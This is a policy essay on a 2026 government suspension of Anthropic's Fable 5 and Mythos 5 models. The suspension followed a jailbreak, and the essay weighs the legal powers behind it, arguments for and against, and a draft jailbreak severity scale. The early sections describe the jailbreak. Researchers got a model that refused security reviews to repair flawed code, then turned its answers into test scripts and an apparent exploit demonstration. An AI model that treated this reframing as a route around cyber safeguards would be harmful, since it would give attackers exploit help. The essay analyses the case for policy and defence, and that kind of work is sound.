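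The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the researchers' report, described their simple technique in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

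In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. But calling the code an "exploit" makes the jailbreak sound much more serious than calling it a "test script".

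The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have demanded a withdrawal without sending the report. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, it was unclear how specific the officials had been and why Anthropic did not comply.

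On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* cites a source close to the company who put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

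On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, after determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

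### What the government had to show

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

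Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the two legal powers the letter cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

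Dawn reported that the letter mentioned this second risk, but Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the letter gave no supporting facts. Gizmodo noted that it did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore had to guess that the jailbreak was the reason.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest official explanation at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the evaluation, but said that assessing risk was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence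 applications.

The government therefore had almost nothing to prove before it acted. "Unacceptable risk" specifies neither a baseline nor a standard of proof, and the department decided whether the risk was unacceptable. After that, the burden of proof was effectively on Anthropic. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic would have to persuade the same department that had just restricted its product. The company could also negotiate, which it did, or sue.

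A lawsuit would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding, because it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

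The government had two possible replies. The first, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. The second is that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters the second by pointing out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

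Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor response to a jailbreak. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and, as Rozenshtein points out, stopped foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the model to repair it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose few vetted users already had most of the abilities that Fable's safeguards block, so a jailbreak of those safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos.

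### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case against the order can be set out as follows:

1. No developer can currently make a model that nobody can jailbreak.
2. The reported jailbreak was narrow.
3. Weaker models that are already public produced the same results.
4. Fable's safeguards, taken together, reduce its risk to about that of models already in use.
5. Therefore the jailbreak did not justify recalling the model.

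Few experts dispute premise 1. Reddie agrees that a jailbreak-proof model is unattainable for now, and warns that requiring one may rule out useful frontier models. This is Demsetz's objection to comparing real options with an ideal. But premise 1 only shows that a jailbreak does not automatically make the safeguards inadequate, so it does not settle whether this one did.

Premise 2 is harder to assess than it looks, because a narrow demonstration can come from a broad technique. The researchers tried certain pieces of code, but anyone can ask for a repair of any code. The technique unlocked one kind of task, not the whole range of help an attacker would need, but it may have worked on many programs.

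The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 did, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who said he had seen the research, found some valid results but "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", according to Gold.

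However, easy flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, because both will find them. It matters more whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The researchers' examples, as Moussouris describes them, were not designed to settle this, since they were known and planted flaws.

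These models do differ, but less than the labels "public" and "restricted" suggest. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, had succeeded more often, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

To support premise 4, Anthropic cites thousands of hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks, a policy that it says hurts it with customers. But it doesn't estimate the remaining risk for Fable 5 or any rival. "Comparable to existing models" is also a modest standard, because UK experts had found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of one of those models, GPT-5.5.

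Anthropic is the only source for several of its claims, including the results for the eight models and the claim that its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats this but relies on Anthropic's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had just led to a ban. But even extraordinarily strong safeguards may leave too much risk if the model is dangerous enough.

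### The case for the government

Officials never published a full argument, but a strong one was available:

1. Anthropic had told the public that its safeguards made a very dangerous model safe to release, and one of them failed within three days.
2. Anthropic held most of the information about how far the failure went.
3. Nobody can take back help that an attacker has already received, but the government can end a suspension.
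4. Anthropic produced a fix within weeks of the suspension.
5. Therefore it was reasonable to suspend the model first and investigate afterwards.

Anthropic can reply to premise 1 that it had promised strong safeguards, not perfect ones, and had predicted that people would find jailbreaks. But the failure looks less trivial under Anthropic's own rules. A list of categories it published after the suspension puts finding flaws that other tools can also detect under "low-risk dual use", some of which Anthropic intends to allow, and writing exploits under "high-risk dual use", which it intends to block. If the demonstration was a working exploit, the technique got Fable to produce something its safeguards were supposed to prevent, even if other models offered the same thing.

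Premise 2 is right about the general imbalance. CNA points out that governments lack the independent access, infrastructure and expertise needed to evaluate companies' models. But in this case the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and officials had access to Amazon's report. They could also have asked CAISI to run the same requests on GPT-5.5, which would probably have taken hours or days.

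The cost-of-error formula for release decisions supports premise 3. Suppose that leaving a serious jailbreak open for 18 days would cost $2 billion on average, and that suspending the model for 18 days over a harmless one would cost $200 million. Suspension is then better if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 200 / 2,200, or about 9%. An official who had only a worrying report to go on and one Friday afternoon to decide could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

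But the $2 billion should include only harm that a suspension would prevent. If attackers could get 90% of the same help from other models, suspending Fable 5 would prevent only $200 million in harm, and the threshold would rise to 50%. Foreign Policy In Focus makes the same point about the actual order, which left GPT-5.5 on the market. The government's case therefore depends on whether Anthropic's premise 3 is true.

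The calculation also changes with time. A 9% chance may justify suspending the model for a weekend, but by the following week Anthropic's technical staff had met officials and outside experts had read the report. An emergency power with a low standard of proof should expire after a few days unless the government produces better evidence, but this order had no end date.

As for premise 4, the fix within weeks shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but not that it needed to. The new classifier also flags more innocent coding requests. Anthropic might have been able to train it without the suspension, while the model stayed available. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem when asked, that is a serious point in the government's favour, but his is the only account of the refusal.

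### Moussouris, the open letter and Tillipman

Moussouris is well placed to judge the report. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and gave her the report, which is a reason for some caution. But she says the company is not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

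She concluded that the technique "should never have triggered an export control". Fortune (2026) reports that she thought the jailbreak was easy but the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. The researchers had asked for the repair and the test, and in her view nobody can remove the ability to do these without making the model worse at defence.

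She was partly wrong about the fix. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but Anthropic says it has blocked the technique almost completely. She also predicted that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's admission about false alarms supports that prediction.

Her argument also poses a problem for Anthropic. If asking for repairs reveals much the same flaws as asking for a security review, then blocking reviews mostly inconveniences honest users, who ask for what they want directly. A classifier based on wording will be unreliable for any task that attackers and defenders describe in the same words. Anthropic could instead check who is asking, as it already does to control access to Mythos 5.

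By SC Media's count, 126 people signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls. The signers included at least 26 current and former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the government should restrict models only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

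Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. Their claim about Chinese models fits the UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyberattacks, though even that delay gives defenders time to prepare.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, criticised the process rather than the decision. She accepts that national security requires discretion, but wrote that "what is striking is the absence of any meaningful process", according to Gold. She also predicted that governing this way would eventually lead to the heavy regulation the administration wants to avoid. Her criticism would still apply if the jailbreak had been serious, because an official who does not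 have to give reasons can be right only by luck or by relying on information that isn't public.

Hyperdimensional usefully contrasts the suspension with how the FDA rejects drugs. The agency must give one of the reasons listed in the law and explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. An emergency order can't include all of this in advance, but the department could have sent Anthropic a written explanation within a few days and set a date for reviewing the order.

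On 18 June, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had required and whether it had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem. Answers would have supplied much of what was missing from the order, including a baseline and a standard of proof.

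### Which standard gives which verdict

The table judges Fable 5, as it was on 12 June, by the standards discussed earlier. It uses the public evidence on cyberattacks only.

| Standard | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No successful jailbreak | Amazon's researchers found one | Fails |
| Pre-AI baseline | A model that repairs code and demonstrates flaws on request probably helps attackers more than older tools did | Probably fails, unless the tolerance is generous |
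| Post-AI baseline | Weaker public models gave the same results | Passes, if Anthropic's tests are right and the technique does not reveal harder flaws |
| Competitors' safeguards | Testers found universal jailbreaks for several rivals but none for Fable 5 | Passes |
| Reasonable care | Anthropic tested for thousands of hours and blocked more requests than in any earlier launch | Probably passes |
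| As low as reasonably practicable | Anthropic built a stronger classifier within weeks, at a cost to honest users | Unclear |
| Same model without safeguards | The safeguards block most of what Mythos 5 can do for an attacker | Passes easily |

The "unclear" verdict depends on how much harm the stronger classifier prevents. If other models offer the same help, the classifier prevents almost no harm, and the burden it places on programmers could be grossly disproportionate. If the technique would also have revealed flaws that only Fable 5 could find, Anthropic should have had the stronger classifier from the start.

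Sacks's public comments fit the strictest row best. He found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could deny that a jailbreak that makes a cyberweapon operable is serious, and he did not compare the jailbreak with what other models allow. Yet according to Hyperdimensional, he had said some weeks earlier that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. By that reasoning, Fable 5 should have passed when judged against a post-AI baseline.

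The burden of proof matters most in the post-AI row. Under the divided scheme described earlier, a government that wants to restrict a released model must show that the jailbreak is serious. The order would have failed that test because the government published no evidence. If Anthropic instead had to prove that the technique could not reveal harder flaws, it might also have failed, at least based on what it has published.

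### What the settlement changed

Lutnick announced on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising, because the executive order Trump signed four weeks earlier made government testing voluntary and created no power to approve models.

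In a letter of the same day, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore can't know how serious a future jailbreak would have to be for the government to reimpose the requirement.

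Other developers of leading models now also have good reason to satisfy officials before a release, although no statute requires it and nobody has published the standard they must meet. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

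### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

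An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

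The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which he may raise but not lower. He might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, he stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

The Log4Shell example mentioned earlier illustrates this rule. A jailbreak that would have ranked as severe in December 2021 ranks as CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because the baseline has changed now that every scanner detects the flaw.

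The rating of Amazon's finding on this scale depends almost entirely on the first axis, capability gain. The technique was easy to use, and anybody could learn it after the press coverage, so it would score highly on those two axes. But those scores don't count if Anthropic is right that weaker models do the same. If an assessor gave it even the lowest positive score for capability gain, the other three scores would count in full. A small disagreement about the baseline could therefore raise a jailbreak's rating by more than one level.

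### Weaknesses of the scale

The scale uses a post-AI baseline, which makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, because a team with ten reports should start with the jailbreak that gives attackers something new. The baseline makes less sense for a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become. A critical jailbreak falls to CJS-0 if somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, even though more attackers then have that ability.

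The baseline could also let two developers with equally capable models each point to the other's weak safeguards to excuse its own. If "existing tools" includes a rival's jailbroken model, a universal jailbreak of either model scores zero, even though attackers would lose that help if both companies fixed their models. The baseline should therefore include only help that would remain available if every developer fixed its model, such as help from published tools and open-weight models.

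Another problem is the emphasis on experts. A jailbreak scores higher on the first axis if it speeds up skilled attackers, and lower if users need expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. That is reasonable for rare, sophisticated attacks. But a jailbreak that turned 10,000 amateurs into competent extortionists could get a low score for capability gain, even though it might do more damage than one that saved a few experts a week of work each.

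A company that scores its own product has a reason to find no capability gain. The rule that assessors may only raise a level offers little protection, because the company chooses the initial score. It also decides which other models to test and how hard to try to get them to do the task. If a rival's model succeeds once in 50 attempts and Fable 5 succeeds every time, a company could report that both "can" do the task.

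It would help if the company published the success rate of each comparison model and an outside body such as CAISI repeated a sample of the tests. The person who reported the jailbreak could have a right to challenge the score. Until someone makes the comparison, the assessor could treat the capability gain as greater than zero, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. Each score should carry a date and a second rating against a fixed baseline, so that readers can see whether a jailbreak has become less dangerous or only less unusual.

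Even a perfectly accurate severity score would not determine what a government may do about a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to monitor reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. But it proposes no severity level at which a government may suspend a model, so officials could accept that a jailbreak was CJS-1 and still order a recall.

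In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page. It was sharing the draft for feedback while working with its partners to turn it into an agreed standard. In December, six months after the dispute, developers and the government still had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is.
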